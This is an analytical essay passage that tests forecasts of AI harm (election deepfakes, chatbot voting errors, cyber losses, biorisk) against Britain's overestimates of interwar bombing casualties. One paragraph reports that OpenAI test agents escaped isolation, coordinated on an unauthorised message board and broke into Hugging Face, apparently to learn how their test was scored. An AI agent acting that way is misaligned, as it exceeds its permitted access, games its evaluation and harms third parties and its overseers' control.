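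By May 2024, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, TechInformed reported. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* says the institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election that summer, and 11 in the European and French elections. The American campaign had far more, though the institute still considered the volume "relatively moderate", as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Even there, its researchers found no measurable effect on the result, according to DIGIT. But they feared that AI-generated threats, and the hype about them, were eroding trust.

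The institute later told Parliament that the effect had been so small because politicians and social media influencers spread far more misleading content through false statements than anyone did with AI, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the main falsehoods in the last weeks of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

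These reviews are good evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one. A fake that changed one vote in a thousand could decide a very close race, and that change would be too small for any opinion poll to detect.

The counts also describe the tools and campaigns of 2024. By 2025 the institute's security centre, CETaS, was reporting newer uses of AI, including attempts to reduce turnout and to corrupt the information that chatbots give. It linked AI-related information threats to at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, although Poland Insight reports that these threats had mostly confused voters rather than decided outcomes. CyberScoop reports that candidates in the 2026 American campaign used deepfakes of their opponents. Many states had passed laws on deepfakes, but The American Prospect (2026) found that most of these laws only require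 campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Deepfakes may therefore do more harm in later elections than they did in 2024, when the warnings were loudest.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Chatbots' wrong answers about voting were a less dramatic harm, but easier to measure in 2026. Many Americans now ask chatbots how, when and where to vote. In a test of seven AI products before the November midterm elections, 14 percent of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

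The organisation behind the test, Innovating for the Public Good (with Gardner, 2026), reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 5.9 percent of the answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. So fewer than half of the faulty answers were likely to keep anyone from voting. About a third of Claude's answers were faulty, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the sample held equal numbers of answers from each product, the other four products were wrong about 7 percent of the time on average. The overall figure would then overstate the error rate for the typical voter, unless Claude and Copilot were much more popular than the others.

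Researchers had warned of this harm more than two years earlier. In January 2024, election officials and others tested five chatbots at a workshop. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that about half of the answers were inaccurate. Four of the five chatbots wrongly answered that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election, although the state has allowed registration on election day since 2019. PBS warned in its headline on the story that such answers could keep voters from the polls.

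The companies' objections hardly changed either. In 2024 Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used an interface meant for developers. In 2026 Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers replied that they had got similar results on the ordinary website.

The tests asked different questions and defined errors differently, so the fall from a half to 14 percent is not clear evidence of progress. In May 2026, a study covered in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) found factual errors in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections. In September, Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) reported that nearly a third of the answers about voting in another study were incomplete or outdated.

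The early warning was also about faulty answers, which is not yet a forecast of harm. A forecast would need further numbers:

voters who ask × share of misleading answers × share who act on them unchecked = voters misled

If a million voters each asked a chatbot one question and 5.9 percent of the answers were misleading, 59,000 voters would receive a misleading answer. If one in ten of them acted on it without checking, 5,900 would be misled. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and tests of chatbots cannot measure the real one because it depends on what voters do after reading the answer. Somebody had noticed this problem in advance, but most of the attention went to a more frightening one, as had happened with the people bombed out of their homes in 1940.

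### A model of cyber losses

Quantitative forecasts of what AI will add to losses from hacking are still rare. The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built separate models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

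attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success = expected loss per year

They estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, for the best AI of autumn 2025, and for AI able to complete every task in two hacking tests. The tests are Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws. Experts judged how much each factor would change if an AI model could complete a task of a given difficulty.

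The chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step, because most attacks need several steps and in the model an attack succeeds only if all of them work. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time. If AI raises each step to 70 percent, the attack succeeds about 17 percent of the time. So a modest error in estimating how much AI helps with each step can cause a large error in the forecast.

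Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to find out which factor matters most. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their chance of success by half, losses would triple. The extra attackers would account for log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63 percent, of the increase, and the better success rate for the other 37 percent. No single factor was the main cause in all nine models.

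The AI of 2025 raised the expected loss from seven of the nine kinds of attack, most of all from amateur phishing. But human experts made estimates for only one kind, ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine of the 43 experts Murray and colleagues approached took part. A language model, instructed to play five different experts, supplied the estimates for the other eight kinds. When it also estimated the ransomware case, its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower than the humans', and the two resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

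In two cases, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the loss. The language model thought that the AI tools of 2025 might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the reduction came from the statistics. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the average depends on the ends of the range as well as the best guess:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

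If the best guess for the damage is $10 million, the average is $23.5 million with a range of $1 million to $100 million, but $10 million with a range of $5 million to $15 million. The language model's ranges were often narrower than those in the estimates for a world without AI, so the average could fall even if the best guess stayed the same.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their more lasting contribution is a set of separate factors that others can correct. Correcting them will be difficult, because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. The estimates for current AI are also already out of date, because they are based on a model that could complete 55 percent of the Cybench tasks, and models have improved a great deal since.

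Higher test scores do not always bring equally large practical gains, as the laboratory trial with beginners showed in biology. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. If attackers are held back by the difficulty of finding flaws, the jump will add less to losses than the test scores suggest. It could still add a lot, because many organisations are slow to repair publicly known flaws.

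### Two large incidents in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack that lasted several days, seemingly mainly to learn how the test was scored. The investigators, two from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, had six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

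AI did almost all the work in the attack on Hugging Face, but the known harm was small. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agents reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. Free Press Journal's *Explained* reports that Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. A forecast of AI's effect on losses should therefore subtract the harm that AI helps defenders prevent.

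SaferAI's model would have missed this incident because it multiplies by the number of people who choose to attack. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen to attack Hugging Face, so the model would have estimated zero loss. Counting 700 attacks would be equally misleading. The agents shared a message board and an aim, so a forecaster should treat them as one event. The cluster of London raids in autumn 1917 posed a similar problem.

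The second incident was far more costly. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, reports that the FBI blamed North Korea within days. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the hackers took more than $6.3 billion and that investigators and companies had frozen about $3 billion of it by early November. Binance closed for several days and replaced the missing coins from its reserves.

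AI seems to have played a much smaller part here. According to Binance's own investigation, covered by Landymore (2026) in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, the attackers prepared for months, deceived Binance's staff and hijacked an AI tool belonging to the company. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thought that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought that even the laundering, which moved the money through about 12,000 wallets, was probably ordinary automation overseen by people.

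### How much of a loss to attribute to AI

Segal's argument concerns the number of steps that needed AI, but a loss can depend entirely on one step. If the thieves could not have entered Binance without its AI tool, the whole $6.3 billion depended on AI, however conventional everything else was. If they would have found another way in, AI made no difference to the loss. A reasonable measure is therefore

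AI's share = 1 − chance of the same loss without AI

Kapoor and Narayanan asked a similar question about deepfakes when they estimated the cost of making them by other means.

Nobody can observe what the thieves would have done without the tool, but their other thefts offer some evidence. The FBI holds the same group responsible for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026. The group could evidently carry out very large thefts without Binance's tool, though none was as large as this one. A low share for AI is therefore plausible, but this evidence is not enough to tell how low.

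Shares measured this way can add up to more than 100 percent. If the theft needed both the AI tool and a deceived employee, removing either would have prevented it, so this method attributes the full $6.3 billion to each. Adding losses "due to AI" to losses "due to deception" would count the same money twice.

### Three annual losses from the same thefts

A day after the Binance theft, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a warning from the commentator Eric Schiffer. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expected such attacks to be "turbocharged by AI" soon. Both forecasts may turn out to be right, but Schiffer's can't be scored because it gives no number or date.

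*Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, gave that figure to the Oxford Union and said AI was helping attackers. He had a reason to stress AI, since a stronger attacker makes Binance's failure look more excusable. His figure is also a poor basis for estimating losses. Greig gives an average loss of $185 million per attack in 2026, from Chainalysis, another firm that traces cryptocurrency. Multiplying the two would give more than $200 billion a year, but Chainalysis's total for suspected North Korean hacks since 2021 is just over $13 billion, so most of the hacks Zhao counted must be very small.

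The table shows three ways to calculate an annual loss from the known thefts between January 2021 and early November 2026, assuming that the $13 billion includes the Binance theft. In the last row, AI's share of the Binance theft is 10 percent, an assumption made only for this example, and its share of the earlier thefts is zero.

| What the forecaster counts | Loss | Years | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
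| The Binance theft alone, as a yearly event | $6.3 billion | 1 | $6.3 billion |
| All suspected North Korean thefts | $13 billion | 5.8 | $2.2 billion |
| AI's share only | $0.63 billion | 5.8 | $0.1 billion |

The estimate from Binance alone is almost three times the one from all the thefts, and nearly sixty times the one that counts only AI's share. It is also the least stable, because a single event does not determine a rate. A forecaster who treated the theft as typical of a month instead of a year would get $76 billion. One who subtracted the frozen money would get $3.3 billion. (The Hugging Face break-in would hardly change any of these figures, since the agents took data and credentials, not money.)

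The figure in the last row depends mostly on the assumed share. If the theft would have been impossible without AI, the figure rises from $0.1 billion to $1.1 billion a year. If the count starts in 2026, on the grounds that AI could not have contributed much before then, the figure rises to at least $0.6 billion even with a share of 10 percent.

Which estimate to use depends on the decision. An exchange deciding how much to spend on security should start from all thefts, because it loses the same money whether or not AI helped the thieves. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI models needs to know AI's share of those thefts, and should expect that share to change as models improve.

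Past losses are a poor guide to how fast that might happen. Chainalysis found that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, but it published the figure just after the Binance theft and probably included it. If there were 40 attacks in 2026, leaving out Binance would lower that year's average to about $28 million, well below the 2021 average.

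## Which features of the bombing error recur in forecasts of AI harm

Writers on computer security drew lessons from the failed bombing forecasts years before anyone tried to forecast harm from AI models. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, used them to question a scenario that American officials and security companies often described, in which hackers disable the power grid, the banks and the transport system, and society falls apart. A 2010 book described an attack that wrecked or disrupted all American infrastructure within fifteen minutes and killed thousands of people.

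Lawson assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could do this much damage, and asked whether society would then collapse. Strategists between the wars had thought bombing would cause such a collapse. In 1925 the military writer Basil Liddell Hart compared a modern country to a body whose nerves could be attacked from the air. Yet Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation during the Second World War. Within a day of the atomic bomb, parts of Hiroshima had power again, and staff from the city's twelve banks were making payments from a single branch.

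Lawson found the same resilience in peacetime. In August 2003 a two-day blackout hit 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost between $4 billion and $10 billion. A sociologist in New York saw no panic or rise in crime, and residents directed traffic themselves.

This is strong evidence against forecasts of social collapse, but it is little help in estimating direct losses, a question Lawson had set aside. The Binance theft, for example, did not depend on anyone panicking. A two-day blackout is also a poor guide to a month without power.

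Lawson also describes how airpower theorists responded when several blackouts in New York in the 1930s caused little disorder. They argued that a deliberate attack would be different. That might have been true, but it meant that no accidental blackout could prove them wrong.

Matthew Dallek draws almost the opposite lesson from the same history in the Berggruen Institute's *To Understand the Future of Cyber Power*. He notes that Dresden, Tokyo and Hiroshima matched some of the worst early fears about air power, and he expects cyberwar to match people's fantasies about it "at some point in the future". He and Lawson disagree less than they seem to, because Dallek is writing about physical destruction and Lawson about how people respond to it. But Dallek gives no date, so his forecast can't be proved wrong. Hiroshima was also destroyed by a kind of bomb that nobody had in 1924, so it doesn't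 vindicate a casualty rate based on the bombs of 1917.

### Friction, and the missile that got through

People who doubt forecasts of very rapid AI progress have used the bomber to make a broader argument about friction. They say anyone in 1932 could have foreseen that many clever people would work on stopping bombers, even if nobody could have been expected to foresee radar. Surprises are also more likely to spoil a complicated plan than to help it, because every part has to work. If a plan has ten steps and an unforeseen problem has a 10 percent chance of ruining each one, the plan succeeds only 35 percent of the time. A forecaster should therefore expect a simple model to overstate how much will happen, or how soon.

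One exception to the argument is the first nuclear chain reaction, which worked much as physicists had calculated because they had a well-tested theory and good reason to expect no surprises. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of terrorism or computer crime.

One reply is that this argument relies on hindsight. Engineers were also working to improve bombers, so someone could have used the same reasoning to predict that bombers would become more dangerous. After the war, governments had even more reason to stop nuclear missiles than they'd had to stop bombers, but they found no reliable defence, so Stanley Baldwin's warning that "the bomber will always get through" describes those missiles well.

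Friction also doesn't explain the relevant part of the British error. Fighters, guns and bad weather reduced the number of bombs that reached London, but they cannot explain why each ton that landed there caused a third of the casualties the Air Staff expected. That part of the forecast was wrong because of what happens on the ground when a bomb explodes, and it would have been wrong even if nobody had invented anything new.

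The record on AI is mixed too. Expecting friction would have helped forecasters predict the result of the Active Site trial, in which beginners with AI did no better at the core laboratory tasks than beginners without it. But it would have misled them about the virology test that a model passed at least five years before most experts expected. Simple forecasts do not all run high, so it is more useful to look for the particular mistakes the British made.

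### Rates taken from a few bad cases

At the end of 1938 the Air Raid Precautions Department based its casualty rate on the three deadliest days it knew of in Barcelona, because they looked most like the attack it feared. Forecasters in computer security are also strongly tempted to start from the most alarming cases. When a large cyberattack hit Estonia in 2007, the speaker of its parliament likened it to a nuclear explosion. A scientist at the NATO cyber defence centre in Tallinn later described the immediate effects as minimal or nonexistent. A forecast based on the speaker's description would have started far too high, as would one that treated the year of the Binance theft as typical.

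Biological forecasters cannot make this mistake so easily, because no AI-assisted attack has happened. An older case shows how tempting it would be. According to Righetti, the anthrax letters of 2001 contained about five grams of anthrax. They killed five people, or one per gram. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax, released from an aircraft over Washington, could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. One death per gram would give

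100,000 grams × 1 death per gram = 100,000 deaths

This is close to the bottom of the official range, but the match doesn't support either number. A sealed letter and a cloud from an aircraft reach people in very different ways, so there is no reason to expect the rate for one to apply to the other.

Righetti instead estimated the severity of an attack from natural epidemics. The worst epidemics raise the average death toll far more than any raid raised the average for London. In most of the sources he compared, the average epidemic killed between 1 million and 4.5 million people. Leaving out epidemics that killed more than 100 million lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. By comparison, leaving out the Odhams bomb lowered the London night rate by about a ninth.

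It is unclear whether basing the forecast on natural epidemics makes it too high. Attackers might choose a virus because it is easy to make, not because it is deadly, and the experts Righetti surveyed thought epidemics with more than 100 million deaths much less likely than the historical record implies. But attackers would be deliberately trying to cause an epidemic. Righetti's range stops at 10 million deaths, which already removes most of the effect of the worst cases.

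### A fixed rate and a growing threat

The Air Staff repeatedly raised its estimate of bomb tonnage but never changed its figure of 50 casualties per ton. New reports on the German air force kept arriving, so it re-estimated tonnage routinely, but for years there was nothing new to say about casualties.

Righetti's model has a similar fixed rate. In the model, AI increases elevenfold the number of people who could make a virus and get away with it, but the share of science graduates who get past the police and other practical obstacles stays at 26 percent. A constant share is doubtful, because anyone who can make a virus today without help is unusually capable and probably also better than most people at avoiding attention. Those who could do it only with AI would be more ordinary. Righetti recognised this problem but assumed that AI's help with planning would roughly offset it. His evidence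 on novices in general suggested a success rate of about 20 percent. Applying that rate to everyone without a biology doctorate would lower the total risk with AI by just under a fifth, which is small compared with the error in the planning rate.

Titmuss's main objection to a fixed casualty rate was that heavy bombing empties a city, leaving fewer people for later bombs to hit. That objection hardly applies to a 1 percent chance of an epidemic each year, because epidemics that rare will not leave attackers short of victims.

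Holding a factor fixed can also make a forecast too low. Righetti found that if AI enabled about 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus and nothing else changed, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. If instead one graduate in a million became willing to try each year, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, they passed 100,000. Someone who measures what AI enables people to do, but assumes that nobody will become more willing to do it, could therefore miss most of the danger. For this reason, Righetti assumed that graduates' willingness would double, although he had no data on how much it would change.

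Titmuss's objection applies more strongly to forecasts of computer crime. Murray and colleagues avoid the worst of the problem by estimating every factor again for each level of AI. A cruder forecast that multiplied today's loss per attack by a much larger number of attackers could overstate the harm, because more ransomware gangs would compete for the same companies, and a company that has just paid one gang has less money for the next and more reason to improve its security.

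### What attackers want and what defenders do

British planners could count German bombers but had little evidence of how Germany would use them, so they assumed an all-out attack. Similarly, people who warn about AI sometimes infer the danger of an attack directly from a model's score on a biology test.

Righetti does not do this, because his model treats willingness as a separate factor, and he gives arguments on both sides. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person, perhaps because a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. Someone acting alone may have fewer people to protect. Covid-19 showed what a virus could do, but it does not seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. On the other hand, al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the attacks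 of 11 September 2001 because it was so large and complex, but later carried it out. Overall, the evidence supports a low number, but it is not enough to determine whether that number should be 0.03 per million or ten times that.

Separating capability from intention corrects an overestimate of harm when the attackers are people. But it can lead forecasters to underestimate harm when AI agents attack a target that no person chose, as they did at Hugging Face.

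The Air Staff allowed for fighters and guns when it estimated tonnage, but the planning rate made no allowance for better shelters or for people leaving the city. Righetti left new safeguards out of his figure of 14,000 deaths a year to show what they would be worth, so the figure is too high if taken as a prediction. The experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* thought that safeguards could cut the risk to about a third of its level, and the planning rate for large cities was wrong by about the same factor.

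Someone still has to put those safeguards in place. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA do not bind every private supplier, and that health systems often detect an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. The police may also be slow. One study that Righetti cites found that lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days (more than five years) after their first preparations, though it is unclear how much they did before then that anyone could have noticed.

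How well people can adapt also depends on timing. London had eighteen aeroplane raids in the First World War, and people learned to take cover after the worst of them. Righetti expects a similar response to attacks with agents that do not spread. He doubts that these could kill more than 1,000 people a year, since that would take at least ten attacks a year with 100 deaths each. In an epidemic, the first attack could cause most of the harm. People would still adapt, as they did to Covid-19, but they would have to do it during the disaster.

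### How the numbers travel

By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the rate of 50 casualties per ton came from. The government kept the papers secret, and each department received only the result. Forecasts of AI harm are much easier to trace. Righetti published his reasoning, his sources and an online calculator that lets anyone change the factors.

Even so, his own report sometimes omits or changes the qualifications on his numbers. The abstract gives 12,000 additional deaths a year and about $100 billion without ranges. The summary gives a range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the total of 14,000, but the conclusion gives 1,000 to 250,000 for the same total. These slips change nothing important, but they show how easily someone could quote "14,000 deaths a year" without knowing that it is a median, that it leaves out new safeguards, and that it depends on AI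 passing two tests.

Contrary evidence also circulates better than it did in 1939, when the Home Office received figures from Barcelona covering almost the whole war and may never have passed them on. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, recommended studying the whole chain of steps needed to cause harm, including materials, skills and laboratories, instead of only testing models' knowledge of biology. Righetti cites it at the start of his report, and he attempts something similar with his model.

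The sceptical evidence was soon out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that the review, published in December 2024, found no immediate risk from the models of the time. By April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were close to its "high" level of biological risk. In May Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon by a factor of 2.53, and introduced stricter safeguards. Then the Active Site trial found no clear benefit for beginners in a real laboratory. Within little more than a year, the published evidence had given readers reason to worry more and then somewhat less.

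Some of the evidence is still private, including tests of DNA screening that several of Righetti's experts cited. Outsiders cannot tell whether this evidence would raise or lower the forecast.

### Panic, and the people who survive

British planners expected mass panic on very little evidence. Stories of social collapse after a cyberattack also rest on the assumption that people will respond badly to a shock, as does the World Economic Forum's warning that false information could destabilise societies, so both tend to overstate the harm. The main biological forecasts avoid this assumption by counting deaths, which do not depend directly on whether people panic, although frightened people could make an epidemic worse or, by staying at home, slow it down.

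Lawson thinks the assumption itself causes harm, because officials who expect panic favour central and military control over helping people to cope by themselves. The later journal version of his paper, also called *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, describes such policies as "counter-productive, even dangerous". In one of his examples, the American military shut down a jihadist discussion forum, damaging unrelated websites and disrupting an intelligence operation that was using the forum.

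The biological forecasts, however, count only deaths, and so risk repeating the most damaging British omission. British planners expected many deaths but had no blankets for people made homeless. Righetti notes that epidemics also cause illness, economic losses and harm to education, but his main results leave these out. For a hospital or a school, these effects may matter more than the number of deaths. A forecast of an average of 14,000 deaths a year, nearly all of them in a few years, doesn't show how many people would need a hospital bed or how long schools would close.

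His figure also leaves out accidents, governments and larger groups, so it underestimates the total biological harm AI might cause. Forecasts of AI harm to elections similarly left out faulty answers about how to vote, because most of the attention went to deepfakes.

### Where the comparison is weak

In September 1939 one government decided whether to bomb London, so a forecaster who misjudged Hitler's plans got the whole forecast for that month wrong. Righetti's model covers about 220 million people, and no single decision determines what they will do, so a forecaster can treat their willingness as a rate, as insurers do with accidents. But the threat of retaliation could also deter Germany, at least from using gas, whereas a lone attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible has little to lose.

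A bombing campaign also produces evidence quickly. Thousands of bombs fell on London within weeks, and officials could compare casualties with tonnage while the raids continued, so the British could have corrected their overestimated rate after a month of bombing. In biology, a few rare events account for almost all of the expected harm, so nobody will be able to correct Righetti's rate after a month, or probably even after a decade.

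The British had an observed casualty rate, though an unreliable one, and most of their error came from trusting it. Nobody has observed how many deaths an AI-assisted epidemic causes. Forecasters of such an epidemic therefore have one less source of false confidence, but they also lack the only part of the British forecast that was based on counting.

AI capabilities change much faster than bombers did between the wars. The planning rate was fifteen years old when the war began, but the bombers of 1939 were still recognisably successors of the Gotha. An AI forecast can be out of date before it is published. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a model had already passed a test that its experts expected a model to pass in the 2030s. Fast change can make a forecast too high if it assumes obstacles will disappear, or too low if it is based on last year's models.

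Finally, modern forecasters publish ranges. If the Air Staff had written "50 casualties per ton, and perhaps anywhere from 10 to 100", the Blitz rate of 15 to 20 would not have refuted the forecast. But wide ranges are hard to prove wrong. Righetti's highest plausible figure for deaths is about 250 times his lowest, so only an extraordinary outcome would fall outside his range.

### How large a discount the bombing can justify

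The first problem with dividing every alarming forecast by a number taken from the Blitz is choosing the number, because the British forecast was wrong by different amounts depending on what one compares. Airminded gives both the largest factor in the table, for the intensity of the attack, and the factor of ten for deaths and serious injuries over the whole war.

| What the British overestimated | Forecast divided by outcome | Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year becomes |
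|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 3 | 4,700 |
| All casualties | 6 | 2,300 |
| Deaths and serious injuries | 10 | 1,400 |
| Casualties per ton, whole country | 12 | 1,200 |
| Casualties in the worst month | 100 | 140 |

Dividing Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year by ten gives 1,400, which is still inside his 90 percent interval of 1,200 to 305,000. A curve fitted to the lower half of his range puts the chance that the right figure is 1,400 or less at about 6 percent. So a critic who divides by ten does not contradict Righetti, who already considered that value possible but rather unlikely. If the critic also divides the interval by ten, it runs from 120 to 30,500, and 14,000 is well inside it. Only the factor of 100 produces a figure that Righetti would have to reject.

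Dividing only the forecast with AI by ten would also imply, oddly, that AI reduces deaths, because the result is 1,400 a year and Righetti estimated 2,000 without further help from AI. The two estimates share most of their factors, so the same doubts apply to both. Dividing both by ten gives 200 deaths a year today and 1,400 with AI, which is still a sevenfold increase.

One case cannot justify the full factor of ten in any event. Suppose a reader begins with no idea whether forecasts of new dangers usually run high or low, and then learns that one was ten times too high. How far this should change the reader's expectation of the next forecast depends on how much such forecasts differ from one another:

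discount = 10^*w*, where *w* = *a*² ÷ (*a*² + *b*²)

Here *a* is the reader's uncertainty about the typical error and *b* is how widely individual forecasts scatter around it, both measured in powers of ten. If *a* and *b* are equal, *w* is one half and the discount is about 3, which gives 4,400 deaths a year. If *b* is twice *a*, *w* is one fifth and the discount is 1.6, which gives about 8,800. A discount close to ten would make sense only if nearly all forecasts of this kind were wrong by the same factor.

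They were not, even in the bombing war. Measured per ton or per bomb, the planning rate was about 3 times too high for large cities, Portal's forecast of German deaths was 3.3 times too high, and Cherwell's forecast of people made homeless was about 10 times too high. Bernal and Garwood's forecast for Coventry was probably two or three times too low. The typical error, taking the fourth root of the product, is

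(3 × 3.3 × 10 × 0.4)^¼ ≈ 2.5

This history therefore supports discounting forecasts of AI harm by a factor of about two or three at most. Even that is generous, because all four bombing forecasts came from a small circle of British officers and scientists and concerned the same weapon.

Correcting the factor that looks wrong is usually better than dividing the final forecast. If the main doubt about Righetti's figure is that it ignores safeguards, applying the experts' estimate that safeguards would cut the risk to a third gives about 4,500 deaths a year. Dividing the figure by three as a general discount gives a similar result, but readers can check the correction by finding out whether the safeguards exist and work.

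Discounting the forecast would change some decisions but not others. A safeguard that prevented half of the additional deaths would be worth $50 billion a year on Righetti's figures and $5 billion after a tenfold discount. If it cost $1 billion, it would be worth buying on either estimate. At $20 billion, it would be worth buying only on Righetti's figures, so the size of the discount would be worth arguing about.

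He also compares his result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition concerns how bad an event would be, however unlikely it is, so a single epidemic of the kind he models would meet it by killing more than 10,000 people. After a tenfold discount, his estimate of 1,200 additional deaths and about $10 billion a year would seem to fall short, but those figures are averages over many years.

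### An overestimate chosen as the precedent

People cite the bombing forecast because it was wrong in an interesting way. Someone who wants to show that experts exaggerate new dangers can always find a case like it, whether exaggeration is common or rare. The case therefore proves that experts can exaggerate, but it is almost no evidence of how often they do.

Someone with the opposite purpose could cite nuclear energy. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 percent, and in 1942 he produced one himself. His success doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because things with a 10 percent chance do happen. The bombing war offers better examples. Haldane told British readers that incendiary bombs were a minor threat, and a few years later they burned down much of Hamburg and Tokyo. The British government also underestimated how many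 people air raids would leave homeless, even though it overestimated how many they would kill.

Quiet years add to the bias. If the risk of a disaster is 1 percent a year, there is a 90 percent chance that nothing will happen for ten years, and people will remember the forecast as a false alarm. A list of failed warnings will include many that were correct. Similarly, suppose someone warns that each more powerful AI model might be dangerous. Being wrong about five models in a row is some reason to trust that person less, but it is weak evidence about a sixth model that can do things the others could not.

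A fairer test would choose cases without regard to how they turned out, for example by taking every official forecast of deaths from a new weapon between 1900 and 1950. It would have to include forecasts that nobody remembers because they were roughly right. Until someone runs such a test, the bombing forecast is most useful as a source of questions to ask about forecasts of AI harm.

### Questions to ask about a forecast of harm

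- How many separate events does the rate come from, and what would it be without the worst one?
- Which numbers has the forecaster increased, and which have stayed the same only because nobody had new evidence about them?
- Who or what would have to act for the harm to happen, and is there any evidence about that apart from what they are able to do?
- Does the figure describe a world with safeguards or without them, and who is responsible for putting them in place?
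- Is it an average, a median or a worst case?
- Do other forecasts that agree with it rest on the same data, or on people who had already seen it?
- Which AI models does the evidence describe, and how much have models changed since?
- What result would make the forecaster lower the figure, and would outsiders ever hear of it?
- What would the survivors need?
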